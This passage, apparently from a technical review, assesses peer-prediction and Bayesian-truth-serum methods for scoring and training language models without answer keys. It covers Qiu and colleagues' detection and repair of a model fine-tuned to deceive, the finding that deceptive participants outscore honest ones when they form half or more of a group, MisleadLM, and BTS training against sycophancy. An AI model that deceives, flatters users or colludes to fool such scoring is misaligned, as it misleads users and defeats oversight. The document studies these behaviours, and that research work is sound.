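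Goel tested the ratio on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, with the model choosing among listed answers. With LLaMA-2 7B, the answer with the highest ratio was right 58% of the time, compared with 34% for the most probable answer. Much of this gain may come from correcting for length, since long answers have low probabilities whether or not they are true. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens was enough to raise accuracy to 54%. For the older GPT-2 models, correcting for length helped little or not at all, but the ratio still raised accuracy by 9 to 16 points.

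The results also varied with the type of question. On questions about people who are easily confused with one another, LLaMA-2 7B improved from 4% to 74%. On the Misinformation category, LLaMA-2 13B fell from 100% to 17%. The correct answer there was often "I have no comment". A score for information penalises such honest refusals, as it does empty filler, because they would fit almost any question and therefore get a low ratio.

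### Informative and wrong

A false text can be highly informative about other texts. Robertson and Koyejo give average scores for several kinds of text, including news summaries and reviews with deliberate errors:

| Text | TVD-MI | Judge that sees the source |
|---|---|---|
| News summary by a person | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Faithful summary by a model | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Summary with altered facts | 0.37 | 0.32 |
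| Summary with an invented conspiracy | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Review by a person | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Faithful review by a model | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Review with falsified results | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Low-effort review | 0.89 | 0.54 |

TVD-MI heavily penalised altered facts in news summaries but hardly distinguished reviews with falsified results from faithful ones. A critic can probably recognise the paper from its topic and method even if the review misstates the results. Because the measure is bounded, accurate details add little to the score once the critic is confident that two reviews share a source. The judge that could read the paper was better at telling these reviews apart. Robertson and Koyejo therefore describe TVD-MI as a measure of information shared with peers, "not correctness", and recommend using it alongside judgement from the relevant field.

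The human reviews scored lower than the falsified ones, perhaps because one model had written nearly all the texts they were compared with. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that GPT-4o may unfairly get the highest score if every reference review comes from GPT-4o. Conditioning on a sample of a model's output doesn't fully solve this. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) found that labels from two different models still shared information after conditioning on another sample from one of them.

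Deleting sentences is also an easier test than adding falsehoods. By the data-processing inequality, deletion cannot increase the true mutual information, but a consistent reversal, such as swapping labels, need not reduce it. A language model that takes a reversed assessment at face value will usually predict the peers' assessments less accurately, so the score will often fall, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this.

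The same arithmetic applies to mistakes that assessors share, including in Qiu and colleagues' method for evaluating models, which uses a source, a target and an expert. Suppose many assessors have read the false claim that a similar subsidy doubled apprenticeships in a neighbouring region. If the source repeats the claim, the expert's probability that the target will repeat it might rise from 0.1 to 0.7. When the target does so, the source gains log 7, or 1.95. Now suppose the source instead reports an arithmetic error in the dossier that nobody else has noticed. The target's assessment doesn't mention the error, so the source gains nothing for finding it, even if it changes the verdict.

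## What did training on mutual predictability achieve?

A score that ranks texts can also be used to choose which of them a model learns from. Qiu and colleagues used mutual predictability to make a deceptive model honest again. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, used it to improve small models at mathematics. Both groups report gains without an answer key, but it isn't clear in either case that the gains came from the mechanism the theory describes.

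### Scoring every answer against every other

Qiu and colleagues extend Schoenebeck and Yu's setup of a source, a target and an expert to any number of participants and experts. Every participant answers the question, then each is paired as the source with every other participant as the target. A participant's score is its average reward as a source over all targets and experts.

The prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions independently. It shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The expert computes the log-probability of Bob's answer to the new question, first with this prompt and then with one that leaves Alice out. The source's reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities. This difference includes the effect of Alice's three earlier answers, so it isn't purely the PMI of the two new ones.

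Scoring about 37,000 questions with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert took 20 to 80 GPU hours. Grading one participant with a judge of the same size took 10 to 30 GPU hours.

### What the two theorems cover

By the first theorem, if all participants and experts share a prior, then honest answers and honest probabilities are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score. The proof reuses the data-processing argument. Qiu and colleagues state the result for experts too, but their proof covers only participants, and the result can't hold for experts. If everyone always writes the same text, an expert can predict it with certainty and get a log score of zero, the highest possible.

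The theorem compares the scores one participant would get by being honest and by lying, so it doesn't guarantee that an honest participant will outscore a dishonest one. In slides on the method, Qiu and colleagues motivate such rankings with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people think the answer is three, but it is four. Someone who knows this can also guess the common answer, but the people who give that answer can't guess hers.

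The source's score cannot reward this advantage if the expert's probabilities are exact, because PMI is symmetric:

log P(B given A) − log P(B) = log P(A given B) − log P(A)

With only two participants, both would get the same score on every question. Yet Qiu and colleagues report that the method often separates the honest participant from the deceptive one in such pairs. If so, the separation must come from the expert's errors or from how the prompts are built, neither of which the theorem covers.

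The second theorem drops the common prior. Participants and experts draw their priors independently from the same population of priors, and two quantities must be bounded. I is the largest PMI, in absolute value, that any prior allows between two participants' answers, and L is the largest difference between the log-probabilities that two priors give to the same answer. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by lying if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

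16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + number of possible answers/δ)

If I and L are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a question with four possible answers requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. A question whose answer can be any text of up to about a thousand characters requires about 1.6 million of each. The proof refers to a bound with ε² in place of ε, which would require even more. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so this theorem gives no useful guarantee for it.

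### Making a deceptive model honest again

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore that accuracy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 on subjects from algebra to law. The set was split in half for training and testing. The expert, SmolLM-135M, has about one sixtieth as many parameters as Llama and received no training for the task. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question formed a pair, and the model trained on 120,000 such pairs. Qiu and colleagues used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

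The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also did better than DPO training on pairs ranked by a judge that graded each answer from 1 to 10, with either SmolLM-135M or Mistral-7B as the judge.

This is good evidence that a very weak model can help identify deceptive answers. But three of the four participants were honest copies of the original model, so the task was mainly to detect the one that differed. The preferred answers probably came mostly from those copies. If so, the deceptive model was learning to write as it had before it became deceptive. When Qiu and colleagues applied the same training to an ordinary Llama model, its accuracy hardly changed. The experiment therefore shows that the training can repair a deceptive model, but gives little reason to expect it to improve the reasoning of a model that is already honest.

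Qiu and colleagues also take the result as a sign that the score withstands optimisation. However, they ranked the pairs before training began, so the model could not search for new responses that SmolLM overrates. It could under GRPO, which applies the score to fresh responses at every step. Majority-vote training also worked at first and sometimes failed only after hundreds of such steps.

### Why a weaker expert can be better at detecting deception

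In a separate set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues varied the expert's size from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The participants were copies of Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma2-27B, some prompted to be honest and others to deceive. A logistic regression then measured how well the scores predicted which participants were honest.

The scores predicted honesty better when the expert was much weaker than the participants and when there were more participants. Qiu and colleagues report that judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with models more than 100 times the expert's size. In this series, only Gemma2-27B with the 135-million-parameter expert has a gap that large. The trend also appeared with MisleadLM, a model whose ordinary training on human feedback had led it to mislead people.

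The smallest judges were a poor baseline, though. A judge with 360 million parameters gave both honest and deceptive participants average grades above 9 out of 10 in every subject.

Qiu and colleagues explain the trend by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out the answer alone, so needs little help to predict what the defendant will say. A weak juror depends on the informant, so an honest informant helps more and a deceptive one does more damage.

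A small calculation supports this explanation but also reveals a problem. Suppose that a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two participants both believe the right answer with probability 0.7, both believe the wrong one with probability 0.1, and otherwise differ. A knowledgeable expert knows these probabilities, so it starts by giving the right answer a probability of 0.8. An ignorant expert can't tell which answer is right and starts at 0.5, but it knows that participants agree 80% of the time. If the target is honest, the source's expected scores are:

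| Source believes | Source reports | Knowledgeable expert | Ignorant expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Right answer | +0.020 | +0.297 |
| Right answer | Wrong answer | −0.297 | −0.743 |
| Wrong answer | Wrong answer | +0.223 | −0.223 |
| Wrong answer | Right answer | −0.190 | −0.223 |

When a source believes the right answer, honesty is worth 0.32 more than lying if the expert is knowledgeable and 1.04 more if the expert is ignorant, as the juror comparison predicts.

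But the knowledgeable expert rewards an honest mistake about eleven times as much as a right answer. It already expected the right answer, so that answer adds little information, while a mistake is informative because the target may share it. This is consistent with the theorem, because honesty still scores higher than lying in both cases.

The ignorant expert has a different weakness because it rewards only agreement. The source gains 0.47 when the two reports match and loses 0.92 when they don't, so a source that believes the wrong answer gains nothing by reporting that belief. A weak expert may therefore be good at detecting deception because it favours the majority, which helps only if the majority is honest.

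### When half the group is deceptive

Qiu and colleagues tested this with groups of four Llama-3.1-8B participants. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive participants scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

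They also compared each participant's score with the score it would have received if it had switched to deception and the others had not changed. With the small expert, honesty scored higher overall in every group, even with three deceivers. So participants can still have an incentive to be honest after the ranking has become unreliable.

The DPO experiment used the ranking to form its preference pairs, so if two of the four participants had been deceptive and Mistral-7B had been the expert, training would probably have made the model prefer deception. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest using large and diverse groups to defend against collusion and to reward information that only one participant seems to have. They describe these remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

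Adding experts isn't a straightforward remedy either, because the effect depends on how they are weighted. Groups of experts tended to predict honesty better than their best member when smaller experts got more weight, but with some other weights, adding experts made the predictions worse. The best setting weighted experts in inverse proportion to their size, so a 135-million-parameter expert counted about 52 times as much as a 7-billion-parameter one. The second theorem weights all experts equally by default, so these results don't confirm it very directly.

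### Good results in mathematics, poor ones in general knowledge

To see whether the score tracks ability, Qiu and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using Mistral-7B as the expert. Larger models tended to score higher. The correlation between average score and average accuracy depended strongly on the subject:

| Subject | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
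| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Each data point is the average for one model in one subject area, so a correlation of 0.80 doesn't show that the right answer to a given mathematics question usually scores higher than a wrong one.

The method may suit mathematics because two correct solutions often share equations and intermediate results, so one helps greatly in predicting the other. Average scores were highest in intermediate algebra and lowest in public relations, marketing and global facts. On general knowledge, the expert may already get many answers right without the source. If the only effect were that it needed the source less, as in the juror comparison, the correlation should be close to zero, not negative. Higher rewards for shared mistakes,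 as in the calculation above, could explain the negative correlation, although the calculation treats responses as single labels and real responses are long texts. Qiu and colleagues observe that the method works better on reasoning than on knowledge.

Assessing the apprenticeship subsidy requires reasoning, but the subject is closer to those where the correlation was weak. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. This seems essential, since less accurate models can get higher scores on some subjects.

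### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

Feng and colleagues use PMI to decide how strongly each model should train on its own answer. Their method, Peer-Predictive Self-Training (PST), works as follows:

1. Before each pass through the questions, the program shuffles the order of the models.
2. The models answer in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the group's combined answer.
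3. Each earlier model computes how much its own answer changes the log-probability it gives to the last one:

   r = log P(last answer given question and own answer) − log P(last answer given question)

4. The program converts r into a weight, 1/(1 + exp(r/3)).
5. Each earlier model trains to make its own answer more likely, with the weight multiplying the loss. The last model trains on the last answer at full weight.

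The weight is 0.12 when r is 6, 0.50 when r is 0, and 0.88 when r is −6. Feng and colleagues reason that a model whose answer already fits the combined answer should change little, while a model that disagrees needs a larger correction.

### Which answers the loss reinforces

The loss as written doesn't make that correction. For an earlier model, it is

loss = −weight × log P(own answer)

Lowering this loss raises the probability of the model's own answer whatever the weight, so the combined answer affects only the size of the update. Suppose the combined answer is 12. One model also wrote 12 and has an r of 6, while another wrote 15 and has an r of −6. Both models become more likely to repeat their answers, and the weight on 15 is more than seven times the weight on 12. To correct the second model, the method would have to train it on the combined answer or make 15 less likely.

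The combined answer could influence the direction of the updates through the weight. The weight depends on the model's parameters, so a program could also adjust those parameters to make the weight smaller. This would make the combined answer more likely after the model's own answer, but less likely when the model sees only the question, as it does when it works without peers. Feng and colleagues describe the weight only as a way to scale the updates, which suggests that the program treats it as a constant.

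A low r also doesn't always indicate disagreement. If a model would have given the combined answer anyway, reading its own answer first hardly changes the combined answer's probability. The model's own answer then has an r close to zero and a weight close to 0.5, about four times the weight of an answer with an r of 6.

The most plausible source of improvement is the update to the last model, which does train on the combined answer. With three models in random order, each goes last in about a third of the passes. The last model learns from an answer it wrote after seeing two others, which may be better than one it would write alone. To find out whether PMI contributes anything, Feng and colleagues would need to keep the sequential answers and either equalize or reverse the weights. None of their baselines does this.

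### Gains and baselines

Feng and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B for five passes on three sets of mathematics problems. SimulEq contains simultaneous equations, MATH-500-Numeric contains competition problems with whole-number answers, and MultiArith contains arithmetic word problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, in percent:

| Training | SimulEq | MATH-500-Numeric | MultiArith |
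|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 26.0 | 64.5 |
| On own answers | 15.3 | 26.6 | 64.7 |
| On answers that match a majority vote | 15.6 | 26.2 | 65.6 |
| PST | 18.6 | 28.1 | 68.8 |

The average gains are 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 points. Gains for individual models range from 0.9 points (Gemma on MultiArith) to 7.7 (LLaMA on MultiArith). All nine are positive, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although several are about as large as the standard deviation between evaluation runs. Larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, also improved.

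Feng and colleagues conclude from the comparison with majority voting that the PMI weights add useful information. But the two methods also differ in whether the models see one another's answers, which could explain the difference in results.

PST also did better than supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on 500 problems from another dataset. The comparison favours PST because it trained on the test questions, though without their answers. Feng and colleagues leave tests on unseen questions to future work, so the gains may partly reflect familiarity with these problems.

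Before training, Qwen was already more accurate than a majority vote of the three models, for example by 32.6% to 25.8% on MATH-500-Numeric. It is therefore less impressive that Qwen, the best single model after training, beat that earlier vote. The tables don't give the accuracy of the combined answers that PST actually used.

The gains levelled off after a few passes. Qwen reached 35.2% on MATH-500-Numeric after the third pass and ended at 33.8%, and Gemma's accuracy on MultiArith dropped to 52.5% before ending at 57.5%. Stopping early might have helped in some cases, but without an answer key a developer wouldn't know when to stop.

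### A theorem that assumes improvement

Feng and colleagues offer a proof that the models' abilities converge. It represents each model's ability by a number s between 0 and 1, and the strength of the group's combined judgement by another, v:

rate of change of s = a × (1 − s) × (v − s), or zero if s is above v

rate of change of v = b × (1 − v) × (highest s in the group)

The constants a and b are positive, so neither quantity can fall. The equations therefore assume that training never makes a model worse, although a developer would most like to know whether it does. They also contain neither PMI nor the loss, so they would be the same for any other method of training on a combined answer.

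They also predict higher accuracy than the experiments showed. As long as one model starts above zero, v grows to 1 and every model reaches perfect accuracy. In the experiments, accuracy on SimulEq levelled off between 15% and 26%.

Feng and colleagues support the theory with a measure they call the generator–verifier gap. One model writes several responses, another picks the one it considers most probable, and the gap is the gain in accuracy over taking a single response. After training, the sum of each model's largest gap fell by 26% to 40%. This fits the idea that models learned to produce the responses their peers would have picked. However, the gap would also shrink if the peers became worse at picking or if a model's responses became more alike.

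### One number for a whole chain of reasoning

Both methods score complete responses, not single steps. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning makes up most of each response and so dominates its score, but DPO still trains the model to prefer one whole response to another. PST applies the same weight to every token of a response. If an assessment of the subsidy correctly argues that most firms would have hired anyway but then misestimates the cost, either method would reinforce or discourage the argument and the error together.

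## What did training on the Bayesian truth serum achieve?

A model is sycophantic if it shifts its answers towards what the user seems to believe. Training on human preferences can make this worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) traces the effect to a covariance. If responses that endorse the user's belief tend to receive higher rewards, training makes them more common.

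Sycophancy is a natural target for a truth serum, because the model often knows the right answer and reports a different one. In August 2026, Mytsyk and colleagues published what they believe is the first attempt to fine-tune a language model with BTS as the reward. They used ChatGPT to draft 1,000 true/false questions, each with a statement from a user who holds the wrong view, and then checked them. For example, the model has to say whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia after a user from Erdenet has claimed that Erdenet is. Training on each question works as follows:

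1. The model writes 64 responses to the question and the user's statement. Each ends with "true" or "false" and a predicted percentage of "true" answers.
2. A program computes the BTS score of each response from the 64 answers and predictions, with α equal to 1.
3. GRPO reinforces the responses that scored above the group's average.

This procedure doesn't use the correct answer. The model is prompted to predict what percentage of people on Earth would say "true", but its prediction is scored against its own 64 responses. It is also told in the prompt that it will be rewarded for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than expected.

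### Why honesty should score higher

Several responses from one model are random draws from the same distribution, so it isn't obvious that each has a private signal. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that each does, because the model can't observe this distribution while writing a single response. The conclusion it reaches is therefore evidence about what the other responses will conclude, just as a person's opinion in a survey is evidence about other people's opinions. Mytsyk and colleagues model sycophancy as a probability λ that a response repeats the user's view instead of the model's own conclusion.

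Suppose a user says that the apprenticeship subsidy will surely work. On half of all dossiers, 80% of the model's responses conclude "fail", and on the other half 20% do. A response that concludes "fail" should expect 68% of the others to conclude the same. If λ is 0.5, half of the responses write "work" regardless, so it should predict 34% "fail". A response that concludes "work" should predict 16%. In a very large group, a response that concludes "fail" has these expected information scores:

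| What everyone's predictions reflect | Writes "fail" | Writes "work" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest responses only | −0.57 | +0.47 |
| Honest and sycophantic responses | +0.13 | −0.09 |
| The exact split in this group | 0 | 0 |

The second row illustrates the main theorem of Mytsyk and colleagues. If the predictions account for sycophancy, an honest answer earns a higher average reward than a sycophantic one for any λ between 0 and 1. In the first row, the predictions don't account for sycophancy, so the user's view looks surprisingly common and the reward makes sycophancy worse.

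The prediction score is supposed to correct this by training the model to predict its own group. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore expected sycophancy to rise before it fell. Four of their five BTS runs on the main model followed this pattern, while a run rewarded for correct answers didn't. However, they ran each version only once.

The third row points to a limit of the method. If every response predicts the group's split exactly, all scores are zero and there is no incentive to be honest. Mytsyk and colleagues assume that the split cannot be known when a response is generated, yet the prediction score rewards the model for learning to predict it.

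### What the theorems guarantee

Another of the three theorems shows that when α equals 1, a response scores best by giving its true prediction, even in a small group. Counting the response's own answer in the group's split rewards shifting the prediction towards that answer, while including its own prediction in the geometric mean rewards shifting it away. These effects cancel only when α is 1.

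The comparison between honest and sycophantic answers holds for sufficiently large groups, and nobody knows whether 64 is large enough. It is also an average over questions, so sycophancy can score higher on some of them. Suppose the responses to a question predict an even split, but 90% of them honestly share the user's view. A response that repeats the user's view scores 0.59, while honest responses average 0.37. If only 10% share that view, repeating it scores −1.61. Sycophancy is therefore rewarded mainly where the model already agrees with the user, which is where it does the least harm.

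The remaining theorem is that a large group can't raise its average information score by agreeing on a common answering rule. But a group that reverses every answer scores as high as an honest one. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to avoid reversal because the model starts out mostly honest, and any mixture of honesty and reversal scores lower than either alone.

If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with certainty, they all score zero. Equal scores produce no update, so BTS neither rewards this outcome nor pushes the model away from it.

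A higher expected score for honesty also doesn't guarantee that GRPO will reduce sycophancy, and Mytsyk and colleagues say they have not proved that it does.

### Results on true/false questions

The main experiment trained SmolLM3-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 of the questions. Mytsyk and colleagues then asked it 100 other questions, each with and without the user's statement. The statement changed the model's answer to 23% of these questions before training and 4% after. Accuracy with the statement rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell from 97% to 95%. These figures come from an ordinary prompt that, unlike the training prompt, doesn't ask for a percentage, so the improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training.

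Some of the errors may not have been sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues print three responses to the Ulaanbaatar question from one training group. In all three, the model reasons that Ulaanbaatar is the capital and that the user is mistaken, then answers "false". The researchers interpret this as following the user, but the model may have been judging the user's claim, which is false, instead of the question. The same thing happens in their example about prenatal vitamins.

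If this kind of confusion is common, the training partly taught the model which statement to evaluate. Sorting the errors by correct answer would help show how common it is, because confusion should cause mistakes mainly when the correct answer is "true", whereas deference to the user should cause them whether the answer is "true" or "false". Mytsyk and colleagues don't report this breakdown.

### Four other models and longer conversations

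Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training on four other models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They also trained each of the five models separately on conversations in which the user objects over five turns. The score for a conversation is the number of turns before the model first gives an unwanted answer, up to five.

A model that never varies its answer could score perfectly on two of the three kinds of conversation. In debates, it only has to repeat its first answer, and in conversations about stereotypes, the right answer is always "false". In the third kind, conversations about a false premise, a coin toss decides which of two options is correct, so a constant answer scores about 2.5.

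| Model | Answers changed by the user's statement | Turns held, all conversations | Turns held, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 23% → 4% | 2.78 → 3.56 | 2.29 → 2.89 |
| Phi-3-mini | 22% → 13% | 3.10 → 4.14 | 2.80 → 2.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% → 33% | 2.37 → 2.65 | 1.59 → 1.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% → 12% | 3.52 → 3.70 | 2.96 → 2.76 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% → 19% | 3.19 → 3.81 | 2.25 → 2.54 |

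On the true/false questions, Llama, Qwen and Gemma barely changed. Qwen had less room to improve, but Llama started out more sycophantic than SmolLM3. All five models held out longer in conversations overall. The largest gains were in debates, where Phi-3 went from 1.5 turns to 4.9 and Gemma from 2.3 to 4.5. None of the gains on false premises met the study's significance threshold after correction for multiple tests.

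Better formatting also explains part of the improvement. An unreadable answer ends the run of successful turns, and SmolLM3 gave one in 20 of 200 conversations, down from 50.

The Phi-3 result on true/false questions needs particular caution. Mytsyk and colleagues normally kept the version of a model whose answers changed least on a separate set of validation questions. For Phi-3, this rule selected a version that gave the same answer to every question and was right 49% of the time. The full BTS reward had therefore led one of the five models to collapse. The researchers replaced the collapsed version by hand with an earlier one, which they chose by looking at its accuracy, so they needed the correct answers to find it. On the validation questions, the earlier version was 84% accurate under pressure, 15 points above any other version saved during the run.

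### Which part of the reward mattered

To find out what each part of the score contributes, Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3 with different weights. They also tried other peer-prediction mechanisms. Before training, the user's statement changed 22–23% of answers under the ordinary prompt and 24–26% under the BTS prompt, and accuracy under pressure was 78–80% with the ordinary prompt. Afterwards, the figures were:

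| Reward | Answers changed, ordinary prompt | Answers changed, BTS prompt | Accuracy under pressure, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTS | 4% | 7% | 93% |
| BTS, double weight on predictions | 2% | 2% | 94% |
| BTS, double weight on information | 9% | 6% | 90% |
| Prediction score only | 9% | 3% | 89% |
| Information score only | 47% | 0% | 49% |
| Correct answers | 5% | 2% | 95% |
| Peer Truth Serum | 7% | 2% | 93% |
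| Robust BTS | 33% | 27% | 66% |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total payment | 22% | 22% | 74% |

Without the prediction score, the model collapsed, and the 0% under the BTS prompt means it gave the same answer to every question. The theory predicts problems without this score, because nothing keeps the predictions accurate, and inaccurate predictions can make a sycophantic answer look surprisingly common.

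The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, since that score doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested explanations. One is that telling the model in the prompt that surprisingly common answers earn a reward discourages agreement. The other is that responses with the majority answer also tend to contain better predictions.

The second explanation would make the prediction score work much like a majority vote. Suppose 70% of a group answers "true". A response that answers "true" and predicts that 90% of the group will answer "true" gets a prediction score of −0.15, while one that answers "false" and predicts 20% gets −0.58. GRPO reinforces the whole first response, including its answer. SmolLM3 was already right on more than 70% of questions under pressure, so strengthening the majority answer would usually help.

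### Is it rarity, agreement or noise?

Robust BTS has the strongest guarantee of these mechanisms, because honesty is an equilibrium in any group of three or more. Yet it failed to reduce sycophancy, while Peer Truth Serum did about as well as BTS. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that a reward works if it is higher for rarer answers, as it is in BTS and Peer Truth Serum. They acknowledge that noise could also explain the failure of Robust BTS, which scores each response against only two others.

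Their settings for Peer Truth Serum count against the conjecture. Each question has its own published distribution, which starts at 50% for each answer and changes only after the group is scored. Each question comes up once per pass through the data, so for the whole first pass the mechanism only rewards matching.

Most of the improvement came during this period or soon after it. On the validation questions, the share of changed answers fell from 22% at the first check to 7% after 1.2 passes, and ended at 5%. Five sixths of the updates in those 1.2 passes included no reward for rarity.

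Noise explains the failure of Robust BTS better. Its score also favours the surprisingly common answer on average. If a share p of the group answers "true" and everyone predicts a share y, the expected advantage of "true" over "false" is

4 × (p − y) × (the smaller of y and 1 − y)

This has the same sign as the difference between the two information scores in BTS, but it is small compared with the variation from one randomly assigned peer to another. Suppose that 80% of a large group answers "true" and everyone predicts 70%:

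| Reward | Advantage of "true" | Standard deviation of scores in the group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTS | 0.54 | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| Peer Truth Serum, first pass | 0.60 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| Peer Truth Serum, published share of 70% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Robust BTS | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, so the ratio determines how strongly an update favours one answer. BTS has the highest ratio because all responses with the same answer and prediction get the same score. Averaging Robust BTS over all possible peers would remove most of its noise and would test this explanation with little compute.

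The most useful missing comparison is with an ordinary majority-vote reward, which Mytsyk and colleagues leave to future work. The results for the prediction score and for the first pass of Peer Truth Serum suggest that a majority-vote reward would also reduce sycophancy on these questions. If so, BTS would have to outperform it on questions where most responses follow the user, because a majority vote would reinforce the sycophantic answer there.

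### Eighty times the computation

Supervised methods achieved similar results with far fewer resources. Mytsyk and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 on examples in which the user's opinion doesn't affect the correct answer. This cut the share of changed answers to 1% and raised accuracy under pressure to 99%. Adjusting only the 32 attention heads most responsible for sycophancy gave 3% and 96%, but the model's accuracy fell when it had to use the BTS prompt. A third method, which searches through possible lines of reasoning, cut the share of changed answers only to 17%, though Mytsyk and colleagues had modified the published version.

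BTS training took about eighty times as much computation as either of the first two methods, mostly because the model writes 64 responses to each question. It ran for about 15 hours, while fine-tuning on examples took less than three minutes. The estimate of eighty leaves out the computation used to generate the responses, so the true ratio is higher. A smaller group of responses would take less computation, but Mytsyk and colleagues didn't try one.

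In return, the developer doesn't need correct answers for the 800 training questions. That is a poor tradeoff for questions about capital cities, but could be a good one where no labels exist. BTS was nearly as accurate on this test as GRPO with a reward for correct answers. All the results come from single runs with one random seed, and the true/false test has only 100 questions, so differences of a few points between methods could be due to chance.

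### Belief and correctness

Accuracy rose because SmolLM3's own beliefs were mostly correct. Without the user's statement, it answered 97% of the test questions correctly, so rewarding it for reporting its own beliefs mostly rewarded correct answers. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the same reward would preserve the errors of a model with wrong beliefs. If a model wrongly believes that wage subsidies usually create jobs, a successful truth serum would make it report that belief even to a sceptical user.

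Every answer in the study was also a choice between two options. Like a majority vote, BTS relies on counting how many times each answer was given, so it can't score 64 essays that are all different. For the subsidy, a developer could apply BTS to the verdict ("work" or "fail"), but the score would not depend on the arguments that led to it. Mytsyk and colleagues did not test whether the training also makes open-ended writing less sycophantic.

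### Related attempts

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the study by early December 2026. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model on a peer score, but did not ask participants to predict one another's answers.

*BASIL* (2025) also proposes a way to reduce sycophancy without labels, but it doesn't use peers. It calculates how far a rational reasoner with the model's initial beliefs should change its mind after hearing the user, then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the response closest to that result. This lets the model change its answer when a user offers real evidence, whereas the true/false test of Mytsyk and colleagues counts every changed answer as sycophancy.

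The nearest independent test of BTS on language models uses it to combine answers, without any training. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of BTS was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, a statistically significant difference. BTS may still be useful as a training reward, since its purpose is to elicit beliefs, but the result gives little reason to expect the answers BTS favours to be more accurate than the majority's.

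## How could a peer score be assigned to a single reasoning step?

To reward single steps instead of whole responses, a developer has to divide a response's peer score among its steps or collect new reports about each step. Three designs follow from the mechanisms covered so far. No paper appears to set out any of them in exactly this form, so unsourced claims about them are derivations from published results, not experimental findings.

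### Design one: how much each step helps to predict a peer

In the method of Qiu and colleagues, the expert could update its log-probability for a peer's response after every step instead of only at the end:

score of step k = log P(peer's response given steps 1 to k) − log P(peer's response given steps 1 to k − 1)

Suppose that an assessment of the apprenticeship subsidy has three steps, and that the peer's response is simply the verdict "fail":

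| Latest text the expert has read | Probability of the peer's response | Score of this step | This score plus all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dossier | 0.2 | | |
| 1. The scheme starts everywhere on the same day | 0.2 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 2. Most firms would have hired anyway | 0.6 | +1.10 | 0.92 |
| 3. The payment is larger than in earlier schemes | 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

The three scores add up to 0.92, which is log(0.5/0.2), the score of the whole response. The step scores always add up to the whole-response score because each intermediate log-probability is added once and subtracted once. If the expert misjudges the unfinished text and assigns 0.4 after step 2 instead of 0.6, some credit moves from step 2 to step 3, but the total stays the same.

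The chain rule for mutual information is the same identity, averaged over all possible responses:

I(X₁, X₂, X₃; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y given X₁) + I(X₃; Y given X₁ and X₂)

Here X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the steps and Y is the peer's response. Each term on the right is the average information that a step adds to the earlier ones. These averages can't be negative, although a single score can be. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) uses a term of this kind to measure a step's information gain. *MITS* (2025) applies the decomposition to a question and a chain of reasoning, and measures how much each step's log-probability increases when a model can see the question. Likewise, an expert could measure how much more probable a step becomes given the peer's response, instead of how much more probable the response becomes given the step. With exact probabilities the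 two methods give the same score, but a language model's estimates may differ.

### Why splitting the score adds no new incentive

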